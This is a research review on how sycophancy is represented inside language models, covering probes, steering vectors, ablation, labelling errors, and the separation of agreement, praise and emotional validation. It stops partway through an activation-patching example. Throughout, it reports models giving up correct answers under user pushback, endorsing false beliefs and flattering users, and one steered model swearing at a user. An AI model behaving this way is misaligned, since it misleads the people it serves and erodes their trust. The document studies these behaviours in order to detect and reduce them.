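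Suppose the activations are pure noise, with *m* examples in each class and *d* independent dimensions of variance 1. The direction *v* is the mean of one class minus the mean of the other. If *x* is a training example from the first class, *v·x* includes the term *x·x*/*m*, which is always positive and on average equals *d*/*m*. For the other class the corresponding term is about −*d*/*m*. Everything else in the score averages zero, with a standard deviation of about √(2*d*/*m*). The AUROC on the training examples is then roughly

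Φ(√(*d*/*m*))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A new example contributed nothing to *v*, so its score is equally likely to be high or low whatever its label, and the AUROC is 0.5.

With *d* = 1,536 and *m* = 26, the formula gives an AUROC of practically 1.0 for meaningless labels. Real activations give lower scores because their dimensions are strongly correlated and so act like far fewer independent ones. With 20 effective dimensions, the formula would give 0.81 for 26 examples per class and 0.63 for 170. The value of 20 is chosen to match the pilot, but the 0.63 is a prediction, and it is close to the observed result. As the Qwen data grew from 52 exchanges to 355, the training score at one layer fell from 0.79 to 0.62. Noise could therefore account for nearly all of the apparent separation between the classes.

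Other statistics can also mislead. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, compared the direction for abandoning right answers with the direction for correcting wrong ones. Their cosine similarity was 0.785, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, which suggested that one tendency produced both behaviors. Lee withdrew the measurement because the similarity was still 0.6 to 0.9 when the labels were shuffled. Lee also found that reporting the best layer, instead of choosing one using only the training data, inflated a probe's AUROC by about 0.02.

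Shuffling the labels cannot catch every error. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a probe distinguished three modes of sycophancy and a neutral baseline on 80 written scenarios, and none of 2,000 random shufflings did as well, so the result is very unlikely to be noise. But the researchers wrote each scenario to fit a category, and if the categories differ in wording, a probe that detects the wording will also beat shuffled labels.

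Another useful comparison is a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper passes 300 film-review sentences through a language model with random weights, and a simple probe still predicts better than chance whether a sentence is positive. The words carry that information, and random processing preserves some of it. A sycophancy probe should therefore do clearly better on the trained model than on a randomized copy, though the papers discussed here rarely report this comparison.

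### Errors in the labels

All these scores depend on correctly labeled answers. A simple way to label a reply is to search it for the right answer, but this fails when the model gives in to the user and still mentions the right answer. For example, if the right answer is Mars, a string search counts "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" as the model keeping its answer, because the reply contains the word "Mars".

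Aamir and Bin Adil instead had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge which answer the model finally committed to. The measured capitulation rate rose by about 18 percentage points in Qwen and 24 in Llama. The judge also distinguished switching to a wrong answer from retracting the right one without choosing another. Llama retracted without choosing another answer in 8.2% of exchanges, and Qwen did so in 1.4%. Computing a direction from the string-matched labels would have averaged many capitulations into the "honest" class.

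Model judges need checking too. In Aamir and Bin Adil's first run, the code marked every trivia answer from a model with 1.5 billion parameters as correct. It searched the judge's verdict for "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT", so it also found a match inside "INCORRECT". They noticed the error because they had read transcripts containing wrong answers. They then audited samples of the judge's verdicts, but did not compare the judge with a full set of human labels. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* reports that a person agreed with GPT-5's labels on 88 of 100 conversations.

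### What the null result leaves open

Aamir and Bin Adil tested two very small models for a single linear direction at the last token before the answer. They used 48 and 40 questions on which the model switched only some of the time. They do not conclude that these models lack any internal representation of sycophancy. The representation could be nonlinear, spread over several dimensions, or confined to attention heads, where Genadi and colleagues found steering most effective.

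A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on where in the conversation the activations are read. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B reached AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.98 on test conversations of the kind they were trained on. The researchers had balanced the conversations for length and controlled for topic and the phrasing of the pushback. But they read the activations at the end of the conversation, after the model had given in or held firm, so a probe could succeed by detecting what the model had just written. Probes could score this high even if the activations before the model's reply carried almost no sign of whether it would give in.

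Size probably matters as well. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) covers eight models from two families and finds no usable direction below 7 billion parameters. Where there is one, the researchers *ablated* it, which means removing the part of the activation that lies along it. If *u* is the direction scaled to length 1, ablation replaces *h* with

*h* − (*u·h*)*u*

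at every layer. This removed about a quarter of the capitulation. By comparison, earlier work on refusals of harmful requests found a direction whose ablation removes the behavior. So the null result for models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters doesn't carry over to larger ones, but even there most capitulation survives without the direction.

Models also give in more often when they are unsure, so a probe for capitulation could largely be a probe for uncertainty. Lee used activations recorded before the first answer to predict whether Qwen3-4B and OLMo-2 7B would later abandon it. The model's confidence, measured as the probability it gave its chosen answer, was already a good predictor, with AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.80. Adding a probe raised the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.06 in three of four runs and not at all in the fourth, and the probe alone never did significantly better than confidence. Low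 confidence doesn't explain every capitulation, though. With room for a full reply, Qwen3-4B still abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence.

### A direction that captures agreement in general

Yang and colleagues' steering vectors had a much larger effect than random noise in at least two of their three models. On open-ended prompts, adding the vector at layer 15 raised the sycophancy score by 26.5 points in SmolLM3 and 27.0 in Tülu 3, while random vectors of the same size raised it by only 4.0 and 1.0 on average. In OLMo 3, the steering vector raised the score by 7.2 points, while random vectors lowered it by 3.6.

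But all 20 of those prompts ended by asking the model to agree, so a vector that made it agree with anything would have worked just as well. The multiple-choice questions are a better test, because on some of them the user rejects a claim and the sycophantic answer is "Disagree". Strong positive steering pushed the models toward "Agree" even on those questions.

The effect was clearest in SmolLM3. Without steering, the model gave the sycophantic option an average probability of 0.83. Adding the vector lowered this probability to 0.65, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.57. Adding the vector pushed the model toward option A, which was usually "Agree", regardless of which option matched the user's view. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the options, the push reversed, so the vector was acting at least partly on the meaning of "Agree" and not just on the letter. Steering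 only during the model's reply removed most of the push but also left very little effect on sycophancy.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, based a test on this kind of problem, writing two opposed opinions on each of 25 topics, such as "Cats are better pets than dogs" and its reverse, or "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is round." In each prompt, Buchan told Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer as a friend in a casual conversation, stated one of the opinions, and asked whether the model agreed. Buchan ran each prompt 20 times.

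Testing whether the model agrees with both sides of a question helps distinguish sycophancy from a stable preference. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but only 16% of the time that movies are better than books, so it had a fairly stable preference. Buchan called a topic sycophantic only if the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time. Seven topics qualified, including cats and dogs, tea and coffee, and city and country life.

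The steering direction was the average activation before disagreeing minus the average before agreeing, taken at layer 8. Buchan used the highest steering strength that kept the text coherent. On the sycophantic topics, steering reduced average agreement by 88.9% from a baseline of 93.2%. On true statements that the model had accepted about as often (95.7%), it reduced agreement by 14.3%. Across all six true statements, including one about dinosaurs that the model had accepted only 55% of the time, the reduction was 20%.

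So the vector makes the model less likely to say that the Earth is round. A conventional test would have missed this because it includes only the false versions, which the model already rejected at least 94% of the time, and steering did not change that rate.

### Why true statements survived better

The gap between 89% and 14% could mean that the vector is partly specific to sycophancy. Buchan argues that a uniform push toward disagreement cannot explain the gap, because both kinds of agreement started at about the same rate. Random vectors, tested on some of the items, produced a gap of only 7 percentage points.

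The argument about starting rates is weaker than it looks, because steering acts on log-odds, and near 100% very different log-odds produce almost the same rate. Suppose the model agrees that cats are better pets with log-odds of 2.6 (93%) and that the Earth is round with log-odds of 6 (99.8%). These rates are hard to tell apart in 20 trials. If steering subtracts 5 from both log-odds, the probabilities fall to 8% and 73%, a gap much like the one Buchan observed. On this reading, the gap arises because the model's agreement about pets was less firm to begin with than its agreement about the Earth.

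Buchan's other results fit this reading fairly well. The lower of the two agreement rates on a topic predicted how much steering would reduce agreement, with a correlation of 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. Buchan notes that this measure may capture how shallow the agreement is rather than sycophancy itself. In one clear exception, the model agreed with both sides on whether zoos are ethical, but steering reduced agreement by only 24%, against a predicted 72%.

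How much steering reduces agreement with true statements also depends on the prompt. At half the steering strength, agreement with three true statements fell from 100% to 97% when the model was playing a friend, but from 100% to 70% when the prompt gave it no role. Each figure is based on about 30 responses, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain. Without the friend role, the model agreed on three sycophantic topics only 5% of the time, compared with 93% with the role. A developer who applied this vector to ordinary conversations might therefore see most of the drop in agreement with true statements but little reduction in sycophancy.

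### Readable but not selectively steerable

Buchan then checked whether the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently. For each kind, Buchan found the ten dimensions along which the activations varied most, then measured the overlap between the two sets on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.15, compared with an average of 0.32 when Buchan divided the same activations at random. The two kinds of agreement thus occupy partly distinct subspaces, but the steering direction lay almost equally in both, with 31% of its squared length in one and 33% in the other.

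The subspaces may differ more because of subject matter than because of sycophancy. The sycophantic activations come from prompts about pets and drinks, while the factual ones come from prompts about vaccines and the Moon landing. A random split mixes these topics, so it would show more overlap even if the model represented sycophantic and factual agreement the same way. A better comparison would split the activations from one kind of agreement by topic.

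Even if a model represents deferential agreement and factual agreement differently, ordinary steering would not target just one of them. Suppose one coordinate encodes whether the model is about to agree and another encodes why. Agreement out of deference sits at (3, 2), agreement with a known fact at (3, −2), and disagreement at (−3, 0) on average. A probe can separate the two kinds of agreement perfectly using the second coordinate. But their average is (3, 0), so the steering vector from agreement to disagreement is (−6, 0), which moves both kinds equally.

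A better choice of vector doesn't fully solve this. Steering adds the same vector to every activation, so for any two activations *h*₁ and *h*₂,

(*h*₁ + *αv*) − (*h*₂ + *αv*) = *h*₁ − *h*₂

Adding the same steering vector to two activations leaves the distance between them unchanged. Steering can therefore be selective only if later layers respond differently to the two shifted activations, or if the vector is added only in some cases.

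Lee steered models toward keeping an answer only when a probe predicted that the answer was right. Without this condition, steering that reduced caving also stopped the model from correcting its mistakes. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81, but accuracy improved by at most 0.4 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and 1.0 in Qwen3-8B. With perfect knowledge of which answers were right, the gains would have been 6.9 and 1.5 points, respectively. A probe can therefore have a good AUROC and still be too unreliable for deciding when to steer.

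Buchan suggests two other reasons why the distinction did not help with steering. Individual attention heads might carry it, but the signal is diluted when their outputs are added to the residual stream. Or it might emerge only as the model generates text, if a small early shift grows in one case and fades in the other. Steering individual heads should be selective under the first explanation but not the second. Buchan used one model with compressed weights and could not repeat the test on Mistral 7B, where the same method reduced sycophancy only from 96% to 85%.

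### Vectors made without any sycophancy data

If sycophancy had a dedicated direction, a vector built from sycophancy data should work much better than vectors built for something else. Kelkar and colleagues provide the best test of this so far, using vectors for general roles. On average, the vectors for Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge achieved 68% of the CAA vector's reduction in sycophancy (measured in log-odds) in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B.

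The 68% is the more informative figure. In Gemma, random vectors of the same size hardly changed sycophancy, and the three roles beat the random vectors' average by 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations. In Qwen, random vectors also reduced sycophancy, and the roles beat the random vectors' average by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations.

A vector for doubt might also make a model doubt true claims. In an early workshop abstract, Kelkar and colleagues reported that the role vectors, unlike CAA, kept the model accurate when the user was right. They withdrew the comparison with CAA in their revised paper because of a grading error. The original scorer matched keywords, and it marked Qwen correct on 13 of 16 factual claims under the Skeptic vector but only 9 under CAA. It had marked a reply as hedging even though the reply agreed that 2 + 2 = 4. When an AI reviewer checked whether each reply contained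 the right fact, Skeptic, Judge, CAA and the unsteered model all scored 16 out of 16.

Except for Devil's Advocate, which left three replies unresolved, the role vectors preserved accuracy on this test, but so did the targeted vector. Only eight of the claims were true, all the replies came from Qwen, and the reviewer knew which vector had produced each one. In Buchan's larger set of trials, agreement with true statements fell by 14%, and eight correct replies can't rule out a loss of that size.

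Another conclusion in the abstract is that sycophancy is better understood as a property of the model's persona than as a single steerable direction. This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Steering toward agreeable roles such as Peacekeeper did not reliably increase sycophancy. For two further critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian, steering toward the role reduced sycophancy in Gemma, while steering away from it reduced sycophancy in Qwen. These results would be surprising if sycophancy simply depended on how critical the persona was.

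Geometry helps explain why such different vectors can all reduce sycophancy. When *α* is small and positive, adding *αv* changes the log-odds of agreeing by about *α*(*g·v*), where *g* is the direction in which the log-odds rise fastest, so any vector with a negative *g·v* reduces agreement. In a space with thousands of dimensions, up to 11 mutually perpendicular vectors could each have a cosine similarity of −0.3 with *g*, and all of them would work about equally well. The role vectors are almost perpendicular to the CAA vector, but Kelkar and colleagues point out that this does not establish a separate mechanism. All these vectors could feed into the same later computation, which might or might not be dedicated to sycophancy.

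The evidence for a dedicated direction would be much stronger if removing it eliminated most sycophancy without affecting agreement with true statements. None of the directions discussed here has met both conditions. The capitulation direction in larger models accounts for about a quarter of the behavior, and Buchan's vector reduces agreement with facts.

### A checklist for published directions

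1. Does the reported score come from questions that played no part in computing the direction or choosing the layer?
2. Does it clearly beat shuffled labels, the model's own confidence, and a classifier that sees only the text?
3. Did the researchers read the activations before the model answered? If not, the direction may only register what the model wrote.
4. Has a person checked a sample of the labels, especially replies that mention the right answer while abandoning it?
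5. Does steering with the direction beat several random vectors of the same size in the same model?
6. Did the tests include users who were right, both sides of each opinion, and questions on which the sycophantic answer is "disagree"?
7. Do the results hold under more than one prompt, including an ordinary one with no role?
8. How much sycophancy remains after ablation, and do vectors built for other purposes work as well?

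## Testing whether agreement, praise and emotional validation share a representation

A direction can pass all of these checks and still control only one form of sycophancy. To test whether two forms share a representation, researchers use a method from neuropsychology called *double dissociation*. If one patient with brain damage can read but can't recognize faces, and another can recognize faces but can't read, the two abilities must rely on at least partly separate processes. The first patient alone would be weaker evidence, because recognizing faces may be harder than reading, and mild damage to a shared process could disrupt only the harder task.

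In a language model, researchers can use steering where neuropsychologists would study the effects of brain damage. They compute a direction for each behavior, steer with one direction at a time, and measure both behaviors. Both need room to change, because steering can't reduce a behavior that never occurs. If each direction changes its own behavior but not the other, the two behaviors are separable.

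### Agreement and praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) applied this test to sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. They sorted replies to a user's claim into a grid.

| | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with the user | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Model disagrees | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

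For example, if a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model also answers 5, the agreement is sycophantic, but if both say 6, it is genuine.

A model might also agree with a false claim because it hasn't learned the correct answer, so Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when asked neutrally. It had to assign the correct answer at least 2.7 times the probability of any alternative, and give that answer in at least 80% of 50 sampled replies. The questions came from nine datasets covering arithmetic, cities, Spanish vocabulary, number comparisons and general claims.

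The researchers varied praise separately by adding compliments such as "You are brilliant" to some replies. They added neutral or negated remarks, such as "You are not exceptional," to others so that the direction would not simply detect any comment about the user. The users introduced themselves as professors, so calling them brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18 was clearly excessive.

At each layer, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction for each behavior in each dataset, then extracted the main component the datasets shared. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. This similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and partly recovered after layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both, with similarities below 0.2 at every layer.

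The early layers seem to encode only whether the reply agrees with the user, while the middle layers also distinguish agreement with a false claim from agreement with a true one. A simple classifier's errors on Llama 3.3 70B fit this account. In the early layers, it misclassified 4,213 of 10,000 sycophantic agreements as genuine, but only 24 as disagreements. In the late layers, it misclassified 749 as genuine. Vennemeyer and colleagues found the same geometry in GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B.

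They then steered three of the models with each direction. Each cell below gives the change in the target behavior, followed by the largest change in either of the other two behaviors, both in percentage points and averaged over layers.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
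| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

Steering Qwen3-30B remained selective even after the researchers removed the directions for the other two behaviors from its activations.

The separation of praise from agreement is convincing but not very surprising, because a reply with a compliment contains different words from one without. Vennemeyer and colleagues trained a text classifier to score the results, and it detected praise with 97.9% accuracy. They also measured praise by having the model complete "you are ..." with an adjective, so the praise vector may control positive descriptions of people more generally.

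The separation of the two kinds of agreement is harder to interpret. Because of the knowledge filter, the unsteered Qwen3-30B agreed with nearly all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. The researchers therefore added the sycophantic vector and subtracted the genuine one. But a single general agreement vector would have given the same results, because adding it would increase sycophantic agreement and leave genuine agreement near its maximum, while subtracting it would reduce genuine agreement and leave sycophantic agreement near zero.

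A test on 2,451 TruthfulQA prompts, run without the knowledge filter, largely avoids this problem. The unsteered model agreed with a false claim in 49.8% of replies and with a true one in 6.2%. Subtracting the sycophantic vector lowered sycophantic agreement by 4.5 percentage points and genuine agreement by 0.2. Adding the genuine vector raised genuine agreement by 2.9 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.9. This is a double dissociation, but the effects are small even though the steering coefficient was eight times that of the main experiment.

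Vennemeyer and colleagues also used SYCON-Bench, in which users press a false belief over several turns. The sycophantic vector made Qwen3-30B give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, and the genuine vector 0.02 turns earlier. However, the two vectors had similar effects on how often the model changed its position, adding 0.14 and 0.10 reversals per conversation, respectively.

### Whether the direction tracks falsehood

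In this design, every sycophantic agreement is a false answer and every genuine agreement is a true one. The two directions might therefore differ only because the model represents whether the answer is true. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

To see how much falsehood could explain, suppose a model represents a reply with only two coordinates. The first is 1 if the reply agrees with the user and −1 if it doesn't. The second is *k* if the reply is true and −*k* if it is false.

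| Reply | Activation |
|---|---|
| Genuine agreement | (1, *k*) |
| Sycophantic agreement | (1, −*k*) |
| Correct disagreement | (−1, *k*) |
| Incorrect disagreement | (−1, −*k*) |

If the four groups are equally large, the average of any three rows is −1/3 times the remaining row. The difference-in-means direction for each group is therefore 4/3 times its own row, and the cosine similarity between the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement is

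(1 − *k*²) / (1 + *k*²)

This is 0.99 when *k* = 0.07 and 0.07 when *k* = 0.93. So a model could produce the published geometry by representing agreement from the start and truth more strongly in the middle layers, without representing sycophancy as such.

Steering would also be selective. Adding the vector (1, −*k*) pushes the model toward agreement and toward falsehood. Both effects favor the user's answer when the user is wrong, but they roughly cancel when the user is right.

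Cases where the model incorrectly disagrees with the user could show whether the difference between the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement encodes truth or sycophancy. If the difference also separates false from true answers when the model disagrees, it encodes truth.

Newer datasets fix other problems, but a probe for falsehood would still succeed on them. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reuses the data from Vennemeyer and colleagues and makes genuine agreements 29% of the negative examples, so a probe for agreement alone will fail. However, the positive examples all endorse a false claim, and the negative ones all state the truth. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses pairs in which the assistant gives the same reply, such as "Yes, that's right," to a false claim and a true one. This prevents the probe from relying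 on the reply's wording, but the label depends only on whether the user's claim is false.

Researchers have also compared sycophancy directions with truth directions, with conflicting results. Genadi and colleagues found limited overlap and concluded that factual accuracy and resistance to pressure come from related but distinct mechanisms. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) attributes the limited overlap to differences in prompt format. It reports that when both tasks used identical templates, 40–87% of the attention heads most important for sycophancy in twelve models were also among the most important for distinguishing true from false statements. Within the top shared heads, the two directions were aligned but not identical, with cosine similarities of 0.43 to 0.81.

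*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements. Each probe worked well on the other kinds but failed to detect sycophantic lies, and a probe trained on sycophantic lies failed on the other kinds. Transfer was substantially better in base models, which suggests that later training moves the representation of sycophantic lies away from that of other falsehoods. But a probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them, so the model still has some direction that they share.

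Taken together, falsehood probably accounts for part of the sycophantic-agreement direction in chat models, but not all of it.

### Factual claims and opinions

Opinions offer another way to test this, since they often have no false answer to detect. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn compared two ways a model can give in to a user. In the factual conversations, the model corrects a false claim, the user pushes back with a phrase like "That's plain wrong," and the model accepts that the user was right. In the opinion conversations, the model starts out neutral and ends up endorsing the user's view. A language model wrote the opening exchanges, but Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote their own replies to the pushback.

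The researchers trained a probe and computed a steering vector for each kind of sycophancy, then tested each on both kinds. The first two rows below give AUROCs, and the next two give the largest change in the sycophancy rate, in percentage points.

| Test | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual probe, on factual / opinion | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.61 |
| Opinion probe, on opinion / factual | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.70 |
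| Factual sycophancy, steered with factual / opinion vector | 68 / 64 | 22 / 11 |
| Opinion sycophancy, steered with opinion / factual vector | 80 / 82 | 59 / 19 |
| Cosine similarity of the two vectors | +0.84 | −0.11 |

In Gemma, the factual and opinion vectors work about equally well on both factual and opinion sycophancy, so the factual vector can't just be tracking falsehood. In Llama, the vectors are almost perpendicular and much less interchangeable, but each still affects the other kind of sycophancy. The opinion vector has half the effect of the factual vector on factual sycophancy, and the factual vector has about a third of the effect of the opinion vector on opinion sycophancy.

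The Gemma probes might transfer between factual and opinion conversations because they detect wording common to both. In the published examples, Gemma gives in with similar phrases in each, such as "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" and "You're right to push back." A classifier that saw only the text of the replies almost matched the probes, with AUROCs of 0.97 on factual and 0.91 on opinion conversations. It would help to test whether this classifier transfers too. The text classifier did worse on Llama, at 0.88 and 0.84, so Llama's activations seem to contain information beyond the wording.

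For Llama, Baez and colleagues also compared one vector computed from both kinds of example with two separate vectors whose strengths they could adjust independently. The combined vector lowered factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14% at best without spoiling the replies, while the separate vectors lowered them to 9% and 7%. Having two adjustable strengths gives more settings to choose from, which would lower the minimum somewhat by chance, but halving the rate for opinions is still a sizable gain. Two models are too few to tell whether the difference in geometry comes from size, training data or something else.

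### Warmth, approval-seeking and conflict avoidance as modes

A person might agree with someone out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid a quarrel. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah looked for these three modes of agreement in Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model 948 situations involving social pressure, each with a system prompt describing one of three personas or a neutral baseline.

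Linear probes identified the condition with 100% accuracy from layer 14 onward. A judge model that read only the replies picked the correct one of five conditions 57.8% of the time. Jain and colleagues take the gap as evidence that the modes are distinct inside the model even when the output looks similar. But each persona's instructions were still in the model's context, so a probe could succeed by detecting those instructions. The probes also reached 96.7% accuracy on written scenarios without persona prompts, but the wording of those scenarios may have revealed the category.

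Interventions gave weaker evidence of separation. Adding a mode's eight main directions to a neutral run recovered 98% of the change in behavior for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing those directions from a run in the matching mode had less than 7% of the effect of erasing the whole layer. Jain and colleagues attribute this to redundancy and a large component that all three modes share.

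They also disabled attention heads one at a time. Of 96 heads, 26 mattered more for warmth than for the other modes, and none mattered selectively for approval-seeking or conflict avoidance. This result is at best a single dissociation. They did not try to steer the model from one mode to another.

Jain and colleagues also suggest that training on human feedback makes models avoid conflict more than it makes them seek approval, because 84.7% of the neutral baseline's nearest neighbors at layer 18 were conflict-avoidant. That would be evidence against an approval-seeking computation. However, the neutral *replies* most often resembled the approval-seeking ones (54.2%), and without a comparison to the model before that training, we can't tell what the training changed. Gemma's behavior when playing someone who wants approval is also little evidence of whether it estimates approval when it has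 no such role.

### Emotion directions and emotional validation

Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test emotional validation. The closest evidence comes from directions for emotions and warmth.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found a causal link between emotion vectors and sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. To compute each emotion's vector, they averaged the activations on its stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed the main components that also varied in neutral text.

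The "loving" vector was strongly active during the most sycophantic parts of the model's replies. In one example, a user said that their late grandfather communicated by flickering the lights. The vector was most active while the model acknowledged that the user was finding comfort in a meaningful pattern, and less active while it explained that brains are good at finding patterns. But the vector was also active on ordinary prompts about a dead pet or a job interview, so it is not specific to sycophancy.

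Adding the "loving," "happy" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic, while subtracting them made it less sycophantic but harsher. When a user claimed to paint future events, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and selective memory. Adding the "loving" vector made it call the paintings "a profound gift" without questioning the claim, and subtracting that vector made it reject the claim more bluntly. When "calm" was subtracted, the model swore at the user and demanded that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

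These vectors therefore affect both warmth and sycophancy. This doesn't show that emotional validation and false agreement share a representation, because the prompts in this evaluation tend to invite both at once. For example, a warm reply to someone who believes their paintings predict disasters can easily end up endorsing the belief.

The effect of calm also seems to depend on the model or the test. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) extracted two axes from emotion vectors in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models, one from unpleasant to pleasant and the other from calm to excited. Steering toward excitement raised sycophancy and steering toward calm lowered it, while random directions had little effect. In Claude, however, adding "calm" raised sycophancy. Sun and colleagues propose that emotion steering works partly by changing the probability of particular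 words, such as "sure" and "sorry." If so, an emotion vector could change sycophancy without involving any judgment about the user.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tested warmth against sycophancy more directly in Llama 2 7B Chat.

| Steering | Sycophancy score | Warmth score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Against sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
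| Toward warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, ordinary vectors | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, after separating the vectors | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Reducing sycophancy also removed more than half of the warmth, while adding the warmth vector left sycophancy unchanged. The second result is only weak evidence that the two are separate, because the vector hardly increased warmth and sycophancy was already close to its maximum. A better test would subtract the warmth vector and check whether sycophancy falls. Mathematically removing the overlap between the sycophancy and warmth vectors recovered some of the lost warmth, so the overlap caused part of the loss, but the model remained much less warm than before.

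Ibrahim and colleagues had earlier found that fine-tuning models to be warmer made them less reliable and more sycophantic. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, repeated this kind of fine-tuning and added a control trained on the same conversations without the warm rewriting. In Qwen3-8B, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 6.4% to 4.4% with warm training and to 4.1% with the control. In a DeepSeek-R1 model, it fell from 4.3% to 3.0% with warm training and to 2.1% with the control. The drop was larger with the control in both models, so warmth was not the main cause. However, both models gave sycophantic answers more than 90% of the time even before the training, so the test could hardly have detected a harmful effect of warmth.

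### Which forms need their own direction and their own test

The direction for praise is nearly perpendicular to those for agreement in every model tested, and tests of factual sycophancy will often miss praise. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) score praise against the quality of the user's contribution and what could be expected of that user, so that congratulating a five-year-old on a simple sum doesn't count as excessive. Their measure agreed with human labels with an AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.700 for a GPT-5.4 judge and 0.763 for existing measures of social sycophancy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning but only 0.3% of those about chemistry, so testing it on chemistry alone would greatly understate how often it flatters users.

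Opinions need their own test in every model, but only some models need a separate direction for them. The easiest way to find out is to compute one vector from factual examples and another from opinions, then see whether each works on the other kind. One vector would probably be enough for Gemma-3-12B, while Llama-3.1-8B benefits from two. Buchan's results showed that genuine agreement also needs a separate test in every model.

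Emotional validation needs its own test because steering against emotion vectors or sycophancy has not reliably preserved warmth, and pruning weights to reduce factual sycophancy has not reduced social sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark of ten-turn conversations, scores empathy separately from sycophancy, on the grounds that earlier benchmarks often penalized models for acknowledging a user's feelings. Whether validation has its own direction is still unknown. To find out, researchers would need to vary validation and agreement independently, as Vennemeyer and colleagues did with praise and agreement. They would need some replies that comfort a grieving user while rejecting the claim about the flickering lights, and others that accept the claim without warmth.

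## Tracing how a user's stated opinion changes the answer

Comparing directions can show which forms of sycophancy have something in common inside a model, but not how a sentence like "I believe the answer is (B)" changes the answer the model gives several tokens later. Only attention heads move information between positions, so some heads must carry the opinion to the last position, where the model predicts the next token. Researchers have started to identify these heads.

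### Reading and replacing a provisional answer

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) includes an example question whose correct answer is D, helium. The model picks D when it is given only the question, but picks B, hydrogen, when the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)." Both prompts end with the opening of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token is the letter it chooses.

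The *logit lens* shows which letter the model favors partway through. After the last layer, a model normalizes the residual stream *h* and multiplies it by a matrix *W*, which gives every possible next token a score, or *logit*. It then turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. The logit lens applies the same steps to the residual stream *hₗ* after an earlier layer *l*:

*pₗ* = softmax(*W* · Norm(*hₗ*))

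If B has the highest probability after layer 20, B is the model's provisional answer at that depth. The lens only detects information that is already in the form the final step uses, so an internal marker meaning "the option the user named" could be present without affecting the lens's output.

*Activation patching* tests which activations cause the answer. The researcher runs the model on the question without the user's opinion and saves an activation, such as the residual stream at the last position after layer 14. They then run the model on the prompt with the opinion, replace the same activation with the saved one, and run the remaining layers.

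The result depends on which layer the researcher patches, because heads in later layers can still read the user's opinion from the prompt. If the researcher patches before the opinion has reached the last position, later heads bring it in and the model still answers B. If they patch after the answer is settled, the model answers D. The layer where patching starts to change the answer is therefore roughly where the opinion starts to arrive at the last position.

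Chen and colleagues measure the effect with the *normalized logit difference*. Let Δ be the logit of D minus the logit of B. Then

normalized logit difference = (Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and a value of 1 means that it fully restored the plain run's preference. For example, suppose the logits of D and B are 6 and 2 in the plain run, and 3 and 5 in the run with the opinion. Then Δ_plain = 4 and Δ_opinion = −2. If patching layer 14 changes the logits to 3.5 and 4, Δ_patched = −0.5 and the result is

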